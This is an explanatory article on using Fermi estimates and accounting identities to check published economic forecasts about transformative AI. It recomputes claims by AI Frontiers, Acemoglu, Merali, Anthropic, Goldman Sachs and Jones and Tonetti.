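# Order-of-magnitude checks on economic claims about transformative AI

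## What an order-of-magnitude check is and which numbers it needs

An order-of-magnitude check is a rough calculation that tests whether a numerical claim could be true, without a full model of the subject. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and two numbers agree to an order of magnitude if neither is more than about ten times the other. Physicists and engineers have long used such checks to catch mistakes. Investors and economists use them too, and have lately applied them to claims about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly economic growth range from a tenth of a percentage point to 30 percentage points. Other claims concern trillions of dollars of spending on data centers, or hundreds of gigawatts of electric power. A few published totals and some arithmetic are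 often enough to work out what such a claim implies.

The usual tool is the Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that breaks an unknown quantity into a few factors that a person can guess one at a time, then multiplies them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who watched the first nuclear weapon test, Trinity, in July 1945. He dropped pieces of paper as the blast wave passed and estimated from their movement that the explosion equaled about 10 kilotons of TNT. The true figure was about 20, according to Luke Muehlhauser's guide *Fermi Estimates* (2013). One success is weak evidence that such guesses are usually accurate. Still, before any diagnostic data came in, Fermi knew the yield was in the thousands of tons, not the hundreds or millions, which is precise enough for many decisions.

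Muehlhauser advises readers who cannot guess a factor directly to set a lower and an upper bound and take the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the bounds on a teenager's daily television time are 2 and 400 minutes, the ordinary average, 201 minutes, is about half the upper bound but about a hundred times the lower one. The geometric mean, 28 minutes, differs from each bound by a factor of about 14.

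The way a person breaks up a problem matters more than how well they guess the parts. Muehlhauser tried to estimate yearly sales of new cars in the United States from the numbers of counties, towns and dealerships and the sales per dealer, and got just over a billion. That is far too many for a country of some 300 million people, so Muehlhauser started again from the population and the share of people who own a car. This gave 5 million, against an actual 5.5 million. Muehlhauser also warns about problems that do not scale in proportion. For example, thirty motorcycles can carry thirty people down a highway at 60 miles an hour, but ten thousand motorcycles make a traffic jam. Growth forecasts do not scale in proportion either, because growth compounds.

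When an estimate multiplies several inputs, independent errors in those inputs partly cancel. In that case, if each of *n* inputs is uncertain by a factor of *f*, the product is uncertain by roughly *f* to the power √*n*. Three inputs that are each good to within a factor of two give a product good to within a factor of 2^1.73, or about 3.3. If all three were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of eight.

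### Testing a claim

Some claims can be checked against an accounting identity, an equation true by definition. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures spending on the goods and services an economy produces, while gross domestic income (GDI) measures the income and costs that arise in producing them, as Treasury & Risk (2026), a finance magazine, explains. The two totals must match, apart from measurement error. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the official US release, GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent after inflation and GDI at 4.4 percent. So anyone who forecasts that AI will double output is also forecasting that it will double total income, and it is fair to ask who would receive the added income.

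Other claims run into a limit, as the billion cars did. A gigawatt is a rate of energy use. Since a year has 8,760 hours, a data center that draws one gigawatt cannot use more than 8.76 terawatt-hours in a year.

The remaining method is to work backwards by assuming the claim is true and working out what else would have to be true. *Fermi Calculation Examples*, an essay on the website gwern.net, gives a good example from finance. The investor John Hempton looked at Sino Forestry, whose business implied that somebody was processing 17 million cubic meters of its wood every year, and asked where that processing was happening. The company was a fraud, and Hempton was able to raise the doubt without access to its accounts.

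A claim passes the check if it is consistent with the identities and limits that apply to it and if working backwards from it turns up nothing absurd. It fails if it violates an identity or limit by clearly more than the error in the estimate, or if it requires something that plainly does not exist. For many claims about AI, the check is inconclusive because changing a single input within its plausible range reverses the result. The check is then most useful for identifying that input.

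An estimate built from three guessed factors has an error of about a factor of three, so a smaller gap between the estimate and the claim is only weak evidence that the claim is wrong. But when both sides of the comparison come from published statistics, or from the claim's own stated inputs, a much smaller gap can show that the claim is wrong as worded.

### Reference quantities

Most checks on economic claims about AI use the same few totals. One is US GDP, taken here from Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a data vendor's table of the official series. Its figures are annual rates (a quarter's output scaled up to a year) in current dollars (not adjusted for inflation). The inflation adjustment matters for claims about growth. In the third quarter of 2026, current-dollar GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent, of which only 4.3 points was real growth.

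The labor share, the fraction of national income paid for work, needs more care because two official measures of it give different answers. The simpler one divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income. It was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The yearly figures in *Shares of gross domestic income*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, fell from 53.0 percent in 2021 to 51.4 in 2024 and 50.9 in 2025. This measure leaves out what the self-employed earn by working, so a plumber who owns the business counts as receiving no pay.

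The other measure covers all workers. It divides labor compensation in the nonfarm business sector by that sector's output, and official statisticians credit the self-employed with an hourly wage like that of employees. This share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The two measures also differ in scope. The business sector excludes government, where pay makes up most of measured output, and the rental value of owner-occupied homes, which involves almost no labor.

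Economic models often use neither number. Many set the labor share at about 60 percent by convention, which is closer to what the statistics showed in the late twentieth century. On a GDP of $33 trillion, a 49.6 percent share is $16.4 trillion and a 60 percent share is $19.8 trillion (own calculation). The difference of $3.4 trillion a year matters in a check on how much money would replace wages, but it is trivial in a check on explosive growth, meaning world output that grows about 30 percent a year.

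| Quantity | Value | Source or basis |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP, third quarter of 2026 | $33.0 trillion a year | Equibles |
| US GDP, fourth quarter of 2025 | $31.5 trillion a year | Equibles |
| World GDP, at market exchange rates | about $120 trillion a year | round figure |
| US labor share, employees only | 49.6 percent of gross domestic income | International Business Times |
| US labor share, including the self-employed | 52.8 percent of nonfarm business output | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
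| US labor share in many models | about 60 percent | convention |
| US private investment | about $6 trillion a year | round figure, 17 to 18 percent of GDP |
| US electricity use | about 4,200 terawatt-hours a year, or 480 gigawatts on average | round figure |
| World electricity use | about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 3,400 gigawatts on average | round figure |
| US adults | about 270 million | round figure |

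Each round figure could be off by about 10 percent. That doesn't matter in a check for discrepancies of a factor of three or ten, but it does in one that depends on a difference of 20 percent.

### A worked example: the quadrillion-dollar gap

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, a guest commentary published in the online magazine AI Frontiers in May 2026, describes how far apart growth forecasts for AI have drifted. It estimates that the gap between these forecasts "nears a quadrillion dollars" (a thousand trillion) by 2035, which "exceeds a decade's worth of current global output." According to the note under the commentary's chart, the calculation applies each forecast's growth rate to US GDP in the fourth quarter of 2025, with 2 percent as the baseline.

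Those inputs are enough to redo the sum. Round the starting GDP to $31 trillion. After ten years of 30 percent growth the economy is 1.30^10 = 13.79 times its original size, and after ten years of 2 percent growth it is 1.02^10 = 1.22 times. The gap in the tenth year is therefore

$31 trillion × (13.79 − 1.22) ≈ $390 trillion (own calculation).

That is well short of a quadrillion dollars ($1,000 trillion). The faster economy would have to grow about 42 percent a year for the gap to reach a quadrillion in the tenth year alone, and no growth forecast in the commentary is that high.

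The phrase "by 2035" can also mean the gap added up over all the years until then. Summed over ten years, the 30 percent path produces 55.4 times the starting GDP and the 2 percent path 11.2 times, so the total gap is

$31 trillion × (55.4 − 11.2) ≈ $1,370 trillion (own calculation).

This overshoots, but the chart runs from 2026 to 2035, and if 2026 takes the starting value, only nine years of growth follow. The sum over those nine years is about $980 trillion, or $996 trillion with the unrounded GDP figure. This is so close to "nears a quadrillion" that it is probably how the author got the number. The headline is therefore correct for total output over a decade, but not for the size of the economy in 2035.

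The comparison with world output is less accurate. World GDP is currently about $120 trillion a year, so ten years of it come to $1,200 trillion, which is more than a quadrillion. The comparison would hold only if world GDP were below $100 trillion, roughly its level in 2021 or 2022. The error is only about 20 percent, and no argument in the commentary depends on it. On the single-year reading the error is much larger, since $390 trillion is a little over three years of world output.

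A larger problem is that the top forecast assumes 30 percent growth from the first year on, which the United States did not have in 2026. On that path GDP would have reached about $38 trillion by the third quarter (own calculation). It was $33.0 trillion, and part of that rise was inflation. People who expect explosive growth also generally don't expect it at once. The commentary's own illustration of accelerating growth has 2 percent in the first year, 8 percent in the fifth and 25 percent in the tenth. If growth accelerates steadily between those years, the gap is only $45 trillion in the tenth year and about $120 trillion summed over all ten (own calculation). The size of the disagreement, in dollars by 2035, therefore depends on when fast growth starts. On this slower path the quadrillion shrinks by a factor of eight, even though the two sides disagree just as much about where the economy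 is heading.

On the steady 30 percent growth path, which illustrates the high forecast, US output in the tenth year would be about $430 trillion. That is $1.6 million for each of today's 270 million adults, compared with about $120,000 now.

The commentary also contains a units error that an order-of-magnitude check easily catches. Its author describes a "25-fold difference" between the economists Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach growth of 18 percent a year, and Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years. The 25 comes from dividing 18 by 0.71, but the 18 is a yearly rate and the 0.71 is a ten-year total. Acemoglu's figure is about 0.07 percent a year, which makes the ratio about 250.

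## The claim that AI will raise productivity by under 1 percent, or by 20 percent, in ten years

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output per unit of labor and capital combined, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, estimated about 20 percent, also over ten years. The second estimate is about thirty times the first, but both economists used the same formula and differ only in their inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* makes the same point about Acemoglu's forecast and the much higher one by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel.

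Other forecasts are of labor productivity, or output per hour of work, which rises more than TFP because firms that become more productive also invest in more equipment for each worker. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent gain in TFP becomes a gain of about 1.2 percent in GDP if the capital stock grows in proportion.

### Hulten's theorem

The formula is a version of a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

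TFP gain ≈ share of GDP that AI affects × average cost saving there.

GDP is the sum, over all the tasks in the economy, of price times quantity. Suppose a new tool lets the same workers and machines produce 1 percent more of a task that makes up 5 percent of GDP. At current prices, GDP then rises by 0.05 percent. The tool also changes prices and draws some workers into other tasks, but these changes barely affect GDP when the improvement is small. In a competitive economy, an hour of work is already worth about as much in one task as in any other, so moving a few hours between tasks adds almost nothing. The calculation is the same whether AI replaces the worker or only helps.

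The shortcut fails for large improvements because the shares change. Suppose tasks that make up 10 percent of GDP become 80 percent cheaper. The formula gives a gain of 8 percent. If people keep buying these tasks in a fixed proportion to everything else, output rises by 8.7 percent. If they instead buy nearly six times as much, so that the tasks keep their 10 percent share of spending, output rises by 17.5 percent (own calculation). Which case is closer to the truth depends on how easily one task can substitute for another.

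When improvements are large, the result also depends on how they are measured. A worker who does a 60-minute job in 12 minutes has saved 80 percent of the time and become 400 percent more productive, and the natural logarithm of the speedup is 1.61. The choice of measure can therefore change the answer by a factor of five. For a job that falls from 60 minutes to 57, the same three measures are 5 percent, 5.3 percent and 0.051, so the choice matters little.

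### Acemoglu's four factors

Acemoglu starts from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate about 19,000 work tasks by how much of each AI could do. He counts a task as exposed if AI could affect more than half the activities in it. Exposed tasks make up 20 percent of US work when weighted by wages, and he uses that figure as their share of GDP.

The second factor is the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI within ten years. Acemoglu uses 23 percent, which Svanberg and colleagues estimated for computer vision tasks. He applies this figure to every kind of AI, admits that the step is "not an innocuous" one, and says he has no other source. Multiplying the two factors gives 4.6 percent of GDP.

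The third factor is the saving in labor cost. One experiment, by Noy and Zhang, found that people finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster with ChatGPT. Another, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, found a speedup of about 14 percent among customer service agents with a custom AI tool. The average is 27 percent. Labor is only part of the cost of a task, so Acemoglu multiplies by labor's share of cost in the industries where exposed work takes place, 53.5 percent, and gets an overall saving of 14.4 percent. The full chain is

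0.200 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066,

or 0.66 percent over ten years, about 0.07 percent a year.

The 0.71 percent figure that AI Frontiers cites comes from the April 2024 working paper. Merali quotes two factors from that version, an exposed share of 19.9 percent and a labor share of 57 percent. Multiplying these by the other two factors, left unchanged, gives 0.70 percent, so nearly all of the revision came from the labor share.

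Acemoglu deliberately excludes any effect of AI on scientific research, which he thought unlikely to be large within ten years. He also excludes new tasks that AI might create, although he says these could add more than the cost savings do. In what he calls a very speculative calculation, harmful new tasks such as manipulative products and cyberattacks make AI appear to add 2 percent to GDP while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent. The welfare figure is 0.02 × 0.36, which later appears in the paper as 0.072 percent, one order of magnitude too small.

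### Changing one factor at a time

The table below changes one factor at a time and holds the other three at Acemoglu's values. The alternatives for the second and third factors are his own. He gets 30 percent for the second if the cost of computer vision falls by 10 percent a year, and 36 percent for the third by adding an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 55.8 percent faster. The alternative labor share, 57.6 percent, is his average for all industries, and the doubled exposure is arbitrary.

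| Factor | Acemoglu's value | Alternative | Ten-year TFP gain with the alternative | Gain if the factor were 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | 20 percent | 40 percent | 1.3 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Share of that worth handing to AI | 23 percent | 30 percent | 0.87 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Labor cost saving | 27 percent | 36 percent | 0.89 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Labor's share of cost | 53.5 percent | 57.6 percent | 0.72 percent | 1.2 percent |

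(The last two columns are own calculations; Acemoglu reports 0.9 and 0.89 percent for the middle two alternatives.)

Raising any one factor alone to its limit gives a productivity gain of at most 3.3 percent. A much larger forecast requires raising at least two factors together. For example, if firms used AI on every exposed task and saved 80 percent of the labor each time, the gain would be 8.6 percent.

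### How Merali reaches 20 percent

Merali's inputs come from a preregistered experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited through the online platform Prolific. Screening removed about 90 percent of applicants. Participants did tasks typical of their profession, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts, and a task took about 26 minutes on average. Each participant was randomly assigned to work alone or with one of 13 language models. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it at least 5 out of 7.

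Participants with a model earned 81 percent more base pay per minute than those without, which equals a time saving of about 45 percent (own calculation). Their work also got better grades. Merali also compared older and newer models and found that each year of progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent. That trend is less certain than the average effect, because in tasks that needed several steps with outside tools it was 4.8 percent a year, not statistically distinguishable from zero. But participants could use the models only through a plain text chat, so the experiment may understate how much time AI agents save.

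To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Merali extends the experiment's 8 percent trend for five years, to the middle of the decade. By then a worker with AI would be 2.75 times as fast as one without, a productivity gain of 175 percent. Merali keeps the working paper's exposed share and labor share but drops the 23 percent step, arguing that running a model costs almost nothing next to a professional's wage. The product is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9 percent.

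Acemoglu's formula uses a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent, but the 175 percent is an increase in speed. A worker who is 2.75 times as fast saves 64 percent of the time. With a 64 percent saving, the formula gives 7.2 percent, and even if AI did the exposed work at no cost, the result would be only 11.3 percent (own calculation). If exposed tasks keep their share of spending, the logarithm of the speedup is the appropriate measure, and it gives 11.5 percent. The result would reach 19.9 percent only if customers bought 2.75 times as many reports and analyses and valued the last one as highly as the first.

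Merali also lowers the estimate by using workers' speed in year five, although a ten-year gain should depend on their speed in year ten. By then, the trend makes workers using AI about four times as fast as unaided workers, which gives a time saving of 76 percent and a TFP gain of 8.6 percent (own calculation).

As published, the gain per task explains most of the thirtyfold gap, because Merali's 175 percent is 6.5 times Acemoglu's 27 percent. But Merali's figure is the increase in output per hour, while Acemoglu's is the share of time saved. In Acemoglu's units, Merali's gain is 64 percent, which is 2.4 times as large as Acemoglu's, and the difference in units accounts for the other factor of 2.8. Merali also omits Acemoglu's assumption that firms will hand only 23 percent of the exposed work to AI, which raises the estimate by a factor of 4.3. With the units corrected, the largest disagreement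 between Acemoglu and Merali is over how much of the exposed work firms will hand to AI.

Merali's reason for dropping the step is a fair criticism of the 23 percent figure. One chatbot can serve thousands of different tasks, while a vision system usually has to be fitted to a particular workplace, so a figure for computer vision is probably too low for language models. But the right figure is not necessarily 100 percent, because a firm has to pay for more than running the model when it changes how its people work.

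### Anthropic's estimate

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an estimate based on how people use Claude rather than on experiments. Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent. Anthropic matched the conversations to occupations, weighted the logarithm of each speedup by wages, and assumed no speedup for tasks that did not appear in the sample. The result is an extra 1.8 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year for ten years, or 1.1 points of TFP growth. Compounded, these come to about 20 percent and 12 percent.

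AI would produce the 1.8 points if it made about 11 percent of all work, weighted by wages, five times as fast (own calculation). Acemoglu's figures are 4.6 percent of work and a far smaller speedup. *AI Economics* (2026), a post on a personal website, attributes the whole difference between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates to the gain per task. That is mostly right, since the gain per task differs by a factor of about six and the amount of work affected by a factor of 2.4.

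The 80 percent time saving is also the weakest input. Claude cannot see the time people spend checking and correcting its work after a conversation ends, and people probably bring it the tasks where they expect it to help most. Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of task length on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, but the test covered task length in one field, not time saved. Anthropic also lists savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent from randomized trials, and one trial in which AI saved no time. Replacing the 80 percent with Acemoglu's 27 percent lowers the estimated gain from 1.8 to about 0.35 points a year, or 3.6 percent over the decade (own calculation).

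In January 2026, Anthropic's fourth Economic Index report repeated the calculation with a million conversations and some corrections. When Anthropic multiplied each time saving by Claude's success rate on the task, the estimate fell from 1.8 points to 1.2. For business customers who connect to Claude through their own software, it was 1.0. The estimate fell further, to between 0.6 and 0.8, when Anthropic also assumed that the tasks within a job are hard to substitute for one another.

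A footnote in the same report describes a much larger sensitivity, to how often a task must appear in the sample before it counts. The economists had to set this threshold because a bigger sample turns up more rare tasks. They chose 200 conversations in a million because that reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year, so the agreement between the two Anthropic estimates does not confirm either one. If they instead count every task with at least 15 conversations in a million, the estimate rises to about 5 points a year, which compounds to 63 percent over a decade. However, the method treats a task as either fully adopted across the economy or not adopted at all, and 15 conversations in a million are little evidence that everyone who does a task will do it with AI.

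### Goldman Sachs and the OECD

The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years and 7 percent, or $7 trillion, to world GDP. According to AI Frontiers, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research body for mostly rich countries, expects about half a point a year. Goldman Sachs treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and expects investors to pay for whatever proves profitable. The OECD gives more weight to regulation, licensing, liability and inertia, which slow adoption even where the technology works.

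Goldman Sachs's figures for the United States and the world are hard to reconcile. An extra 1.5 points of growth a year for ten years would raise US output by about 16 percent. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so this would supply about 4 points of the 7 percent world gain, and the rest of the world would gain just under 4 percent (own calculation). Countries with many office workers may well gain more, but a US gain four times that of the rest of the world is a large difference.

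If AI saves 27 percent of the time on the work it is used for, it must be used for 47 percent of all work, measured by wages, to produce the gain Goldman Sachs forecasts. If it saves 45 percent, as in Merali's experiment, the required share is 25 percent. For the OECD's forecast, the shares are 16 percent and 8 percent (own calculation, with logarithmic speedups). Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, as Acemoglu uses them, imply that AI could affect 20 percent of work. Both OECD shares are below that limit, though at the smaller time saving firms would have to use AI for most of the exposed work. The Goldman Sachs forecast exceeds the limit at either saving, so it depends on AI becoming able to do work that the ratings exclude.

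| Estimate | Published figure | Ten-year gain in TFP | Ten-year gain in labor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66 percent in total | 0.66 percent | about 1.2 percent |
| OECD | about 0.5 points a year | not given | about 5 percent |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year | not given | about 16 percent |
| Anthropic | 1.8 points a year | about 12 percent | about 20 percent |
| Merali, as published | 19.9 percent in total | 19.9 percent | not given |
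| Merali, with a 64 percent time saving | own calculation | 7.2 percent | not given |

### Adoption, time savings and measured growth

A gain of 0.66 percent, Acemoglu's figure, requires little use of AI. If people save 45 percent of their time when they use AI on an exposed task, they need to use it on only 14 percent of exposed tasks to reach this gain (own calculation). According to US Census Bureau data that AI Frontiers cited in May 2026, adoption was below 10 percent in most sectors. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a firm that counts as an adopter may use AI on only a few tasks, and large firms account for more of the economy than their number suggests. Still, if people save as much time on the job as in the experiment, adoption does not have to grow much for the gain to exceed 0.66 percent.

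Time saved on individual tasks may not produce an equal gain in productivity. A worker who drafts a memo in half the time may spend the time saved on something of little value, or wait for a colleague's approval. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), a review of the research on firms, cites Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Danish administrative records, which found that chatbot adoption had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours. The economist Chad Syverson (2026) concludes that a few case studies show convincing gains in particular businesses, but that nobody can yet be certain of an effect on the whole economy.

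Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the past two years. Anthropic gives an average of 2.1 percent a year since 1947 and 1.8 percent since 2019. If growth would have been 1.8 percent without AI, then AI added 0.3 percentage points in the latest year. This is several times Acemoglu's yearly figure, even after conversion to labor productivity, but a sixth of Anthropic's and a fifth of Goldman Sachs'.

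That comparison is weak evidence against the high forecasts, because they are ten-year averages and most of the gain arrives late if adoption is gradual. It is also weak support for Acemoglu's forecast, because an effect of about a tenth of a point a year is too small to detect in a series that moves by more than that from quarter to quarter. The measured growth does rule out AI having already added 1.5 or 1.8 points to growth by 2026, unless growth without AI had fallen to about half a percent.

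Economists disagree about what the recent data show. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University wrote in a Financial Times op-ed, reported in February by Fortune (2026), that the United States was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase." He cautioned that confirming the trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. In March the economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that newly revised figures had begun to show gains from AI, which an earlier version of the post had not found. Acemoglu, in an August article in Fortune (2026), saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. Such gains can come late partly because firms must first reorganize, and Acemoglu cites research in which productivity stays flat for at least 20 years after a new digital technology. If AI followed that pattern, a ten-year forecast would miss most of the effect.

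### Frozen capability and hard tasks

The most common objection to Acemoglu's estimate is that it assumes AI will stay as capable as early models. His 27 percent figure comes partly from an experiment with ChatGPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and the exposure ratings are nearly as old. According to the current version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu said in an October 2026 interview that AI agents had arrived sooner than he expected, but that their adoption in production was still slow. Anthropic's estimate also holds capability fixed, at its late-2025 level, so the company suggests the estimate could be close to a lower bound.

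Merali's trend can be used to estimate how much Acemoglu's result depends on holding the time saving at 27 percent. If the time per task falls by a further 8 percent a year for ten years, the saving grows to 68 percent, and his calculation gives a gain of 1.7 percent, or 2.8 percent with logarithmic speedups (own calculation). A large gain would therefore require AI that can do more kinds of work, not just better performance on the same 4.6 percent of the economy. If AI could do half of all work, firms used it for all of that half, and it saved the same 68 percent, the gain would be about 18 percent.

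Acemoglu replies that the remaining work is harder to learn. He calls a task easy if it has a reliable, observable measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. Boiling an egg and writing a well-known piece of code are easy in this sense, because anybody can see whether the result is right. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because the answer depends on the patient's history and on many rare conditions, and there is no large collection of confirmed diagnoses and cures to learn from. An AI model must learn from what doctors do without a good way to tell which doctors are right, so Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as the average doctor and to save little.

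Acemoglu and an assistant used manual coding and machine learning to classify the 4,089 exposed tasks, and rated about 73 percent as easy. For the hard ones he assumes a labor saving of 7 percent, half of what the customer service experiment found, which lowers the ten-year gain from 0.66 to 0.53 percent. The correction is small because it applies only within the 4.6 percent. The argument matters much more as a reason to doubt that AI will spread to the other 80 percent of work, but his calculation does not apply it there.

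Merali's experiment offers some evidence on both sides. Experts graded reports and analyses that have no objective score, and the best models working alone averaged above 6 out of 7, while unaided professionals averaged 3.5. This contradicts the prediction that, without a clear measure of success, AI will only match the average human. But when professionals used those same models, their work scored about 4.3, no better than with weaker models, because the professionals made good drafts worse. The tasks were also short and self-contained, unlike a diagnosis that takes months to prove right or wrong. If hard tasks still need a person to judge the result, that person's time and judgment will limit the gain even as models improve.

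## The claim that automating office work will bring double-digit growth

Anthropic estimates that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would bring total US growth to about 4 percent. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a higher figure in the New York Times on February 12, 2026. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), an essay about advanced economies, reports him as saying that AI could push growth to "something like 10-15 percent per year."

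The Stanford economist Charles Jones described the reasoning behind such forecasts in the slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). In this scenario, AI first automates office work, starting with most coding and moving on to most cognitive tasks, meaning anything that a person could do remotely with a computer. The same AI then invents better chips, medicines and robots, and the robots take over physical tasks.

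Growth of 10 percent a year is more dramatic than it sounds. Moll and Imas advise first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. At 10 percent, the economy would be 4.2 times as large after 15 years, and at 15 percent 8.1 times, compared with 1.3 times at the usual 2 percent (own calculation). If the claim were true, the economy after ten years would be 2.1 to 3.3 times as large as it would have been without AI. Whether free office work could produce a gain that large depends on how much the rest of the economy limits it.

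### The weak-links formula

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a chain of tasks that all have to be done. Some are weak links, which stay slow or scarce and so limit total output however good the others become. The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential.

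The formula takes a few steps to derive. Let A be the output of the tasks that AI automates, B the output of all other tasks, and *p* = (1 − σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below 1. Total output Y then satisfies

1/Y^p = a/A^p + b/B^p,

where a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive economy, the first term on the right makes up the same fraction of the total as the automated tasks do of GDP. Call that fraction *s*. If AI makes A infinite, the first term vanishes and the right side shrinks to 1 − *s* of its old value. Solving for Y gives

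new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 0.5, *p* equals 1, and the times taken by the tasks add up like the legs of a journey. If a leg that took a third of the time becomes instantaneous, the trip takes two thirds as long, so a driver can make 1.5 trips in the time one used to take.

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI made it free and unlimited, output would rise by about 2 percent with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, and by 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. For cognitive work, they assume that labor receives the conventional two thirds of GDP and that AI automates half of that labor, so the automated share of GDP, *s*, is one third. Output is then 1.19 times as large at σ = 0.3 (they report 1.18), 1.5 times at 0.5 and 3.4 times at 0.75. At σ = 1 or more the gain is infinite, because enough of one task can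 then replace any other.

The evidence on σ is indirect. Most studies estimate how easily capital as a whole substitutes for labor as a whole. One review argues for a mean of 0.3, while other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these numbers are upper bounds on σ, since firms that can also switch tasks from workers to machines have more room to substitute. They also point out that the share of US business income paid for information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power grew enormously over the same period. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown. However, some studies of occupations find values above 1, at which the limit disappears.

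The same researchers may since have lowered their value of σ. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) reports a recent result of theirs about tasks worth 1 percent of GDP. A tenfold productivity gain in those tasks adds less than 1 percent to output, but a tenfold loss cuts output by 68 percent. The formula above gives a fall of 68 percent at σ = 0.2, 39 percent at 0.3 and only 8 percent at 0.5 (own calculation). So the result probably assumes σ = 0.2, and the loss is so large mostly because of that choice.

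### What "nothing else changes" leaves out

Jones and Tonetti's formula assumes that the rest of the economy stays the same. The remaining tasks keep the workers and machines they had, while the accountants and programmers whose work AI now does for free, and the offices they used, produce nothing.

Suppose instead that all these inputs move to the remaining tasks and are as efficient there as the inputs already in place. Office work used one third of all inputs, so the other tasks now have 1.5 times as much as before, and their output rises by the same factor. Total output does too, because unlimited office work no longer limits it. The gain at σ = 0.3 becomes 1.19 × 1.5 = 1.78. For any *s*, moving the inputs multiplies the original result by 1/(1 − s), which raises the exponent from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ) (own calculation). Jones and Tonetti use this second exponent elsewhere in the paper,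 for the case where a given number of workers concentrates on fewer tasks.

The 1.78 is too high in one respect, because it rests on the assumption that displaced accountants can replace machines as easily as they can replace nurses. If displaced office workers can take over only work that people do, and the amount of capital stays the same, the figure falls to 1.48. Over time, though, firms would add equipment in hospitals and on building sites, because the extra workers there would make it more profitable. If they did so until the return on capital fell back to its old level, output and the capital stock would both reach 2.7 times their starting levels. At Jones and Tonetti's ratio of capital to yearly output, 2.5, the extra investment comes to more than four years of today's GDP (own calculation), so this gain could not arrive quickly.

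With the same σ and the same AI, the answer therefore ranges from 19 percent to 170 percent, depending on what happens to the displaced workers and to investment. The gap grows as AI automates more tasks. If AI automated 95 percent of all tasks and σ were 0.3, the economy would be 3.6 times its previous size under the original formula, and 72 times its previous size if the freed inputs moved to the remaining 5 percent of tasks.

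### From a one-time gain to a growth rate

All of these figures are one-time gains. Once AI does all the office work, output is higher but the extra growth stops. The contribution to yearly growth depends on how many years the change takes, and the table spreads each gain evenly over those years.

| What AI makes free | σ | Other assumption | Total gain | Extra growth over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
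|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5 | other inputs fixed | 1.02 times | 0.4 points a year | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Office work | 0.3 | other inputs fixed | 1.19 times | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Office work | 0.5 | other inputs fixed | 1.5 times | 8.4 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Office work | 0.3 | freed inputs move | 1.78 times | 12.3 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Office work | 0.5 | freed inputs move | 2.25 times | 17.6 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
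| Office work | 0.75 | other inputs fixed | 3.4 times | 27.5 | 12.9 | 6.3 |

(Own calculations. Office work is one third of GDP.)

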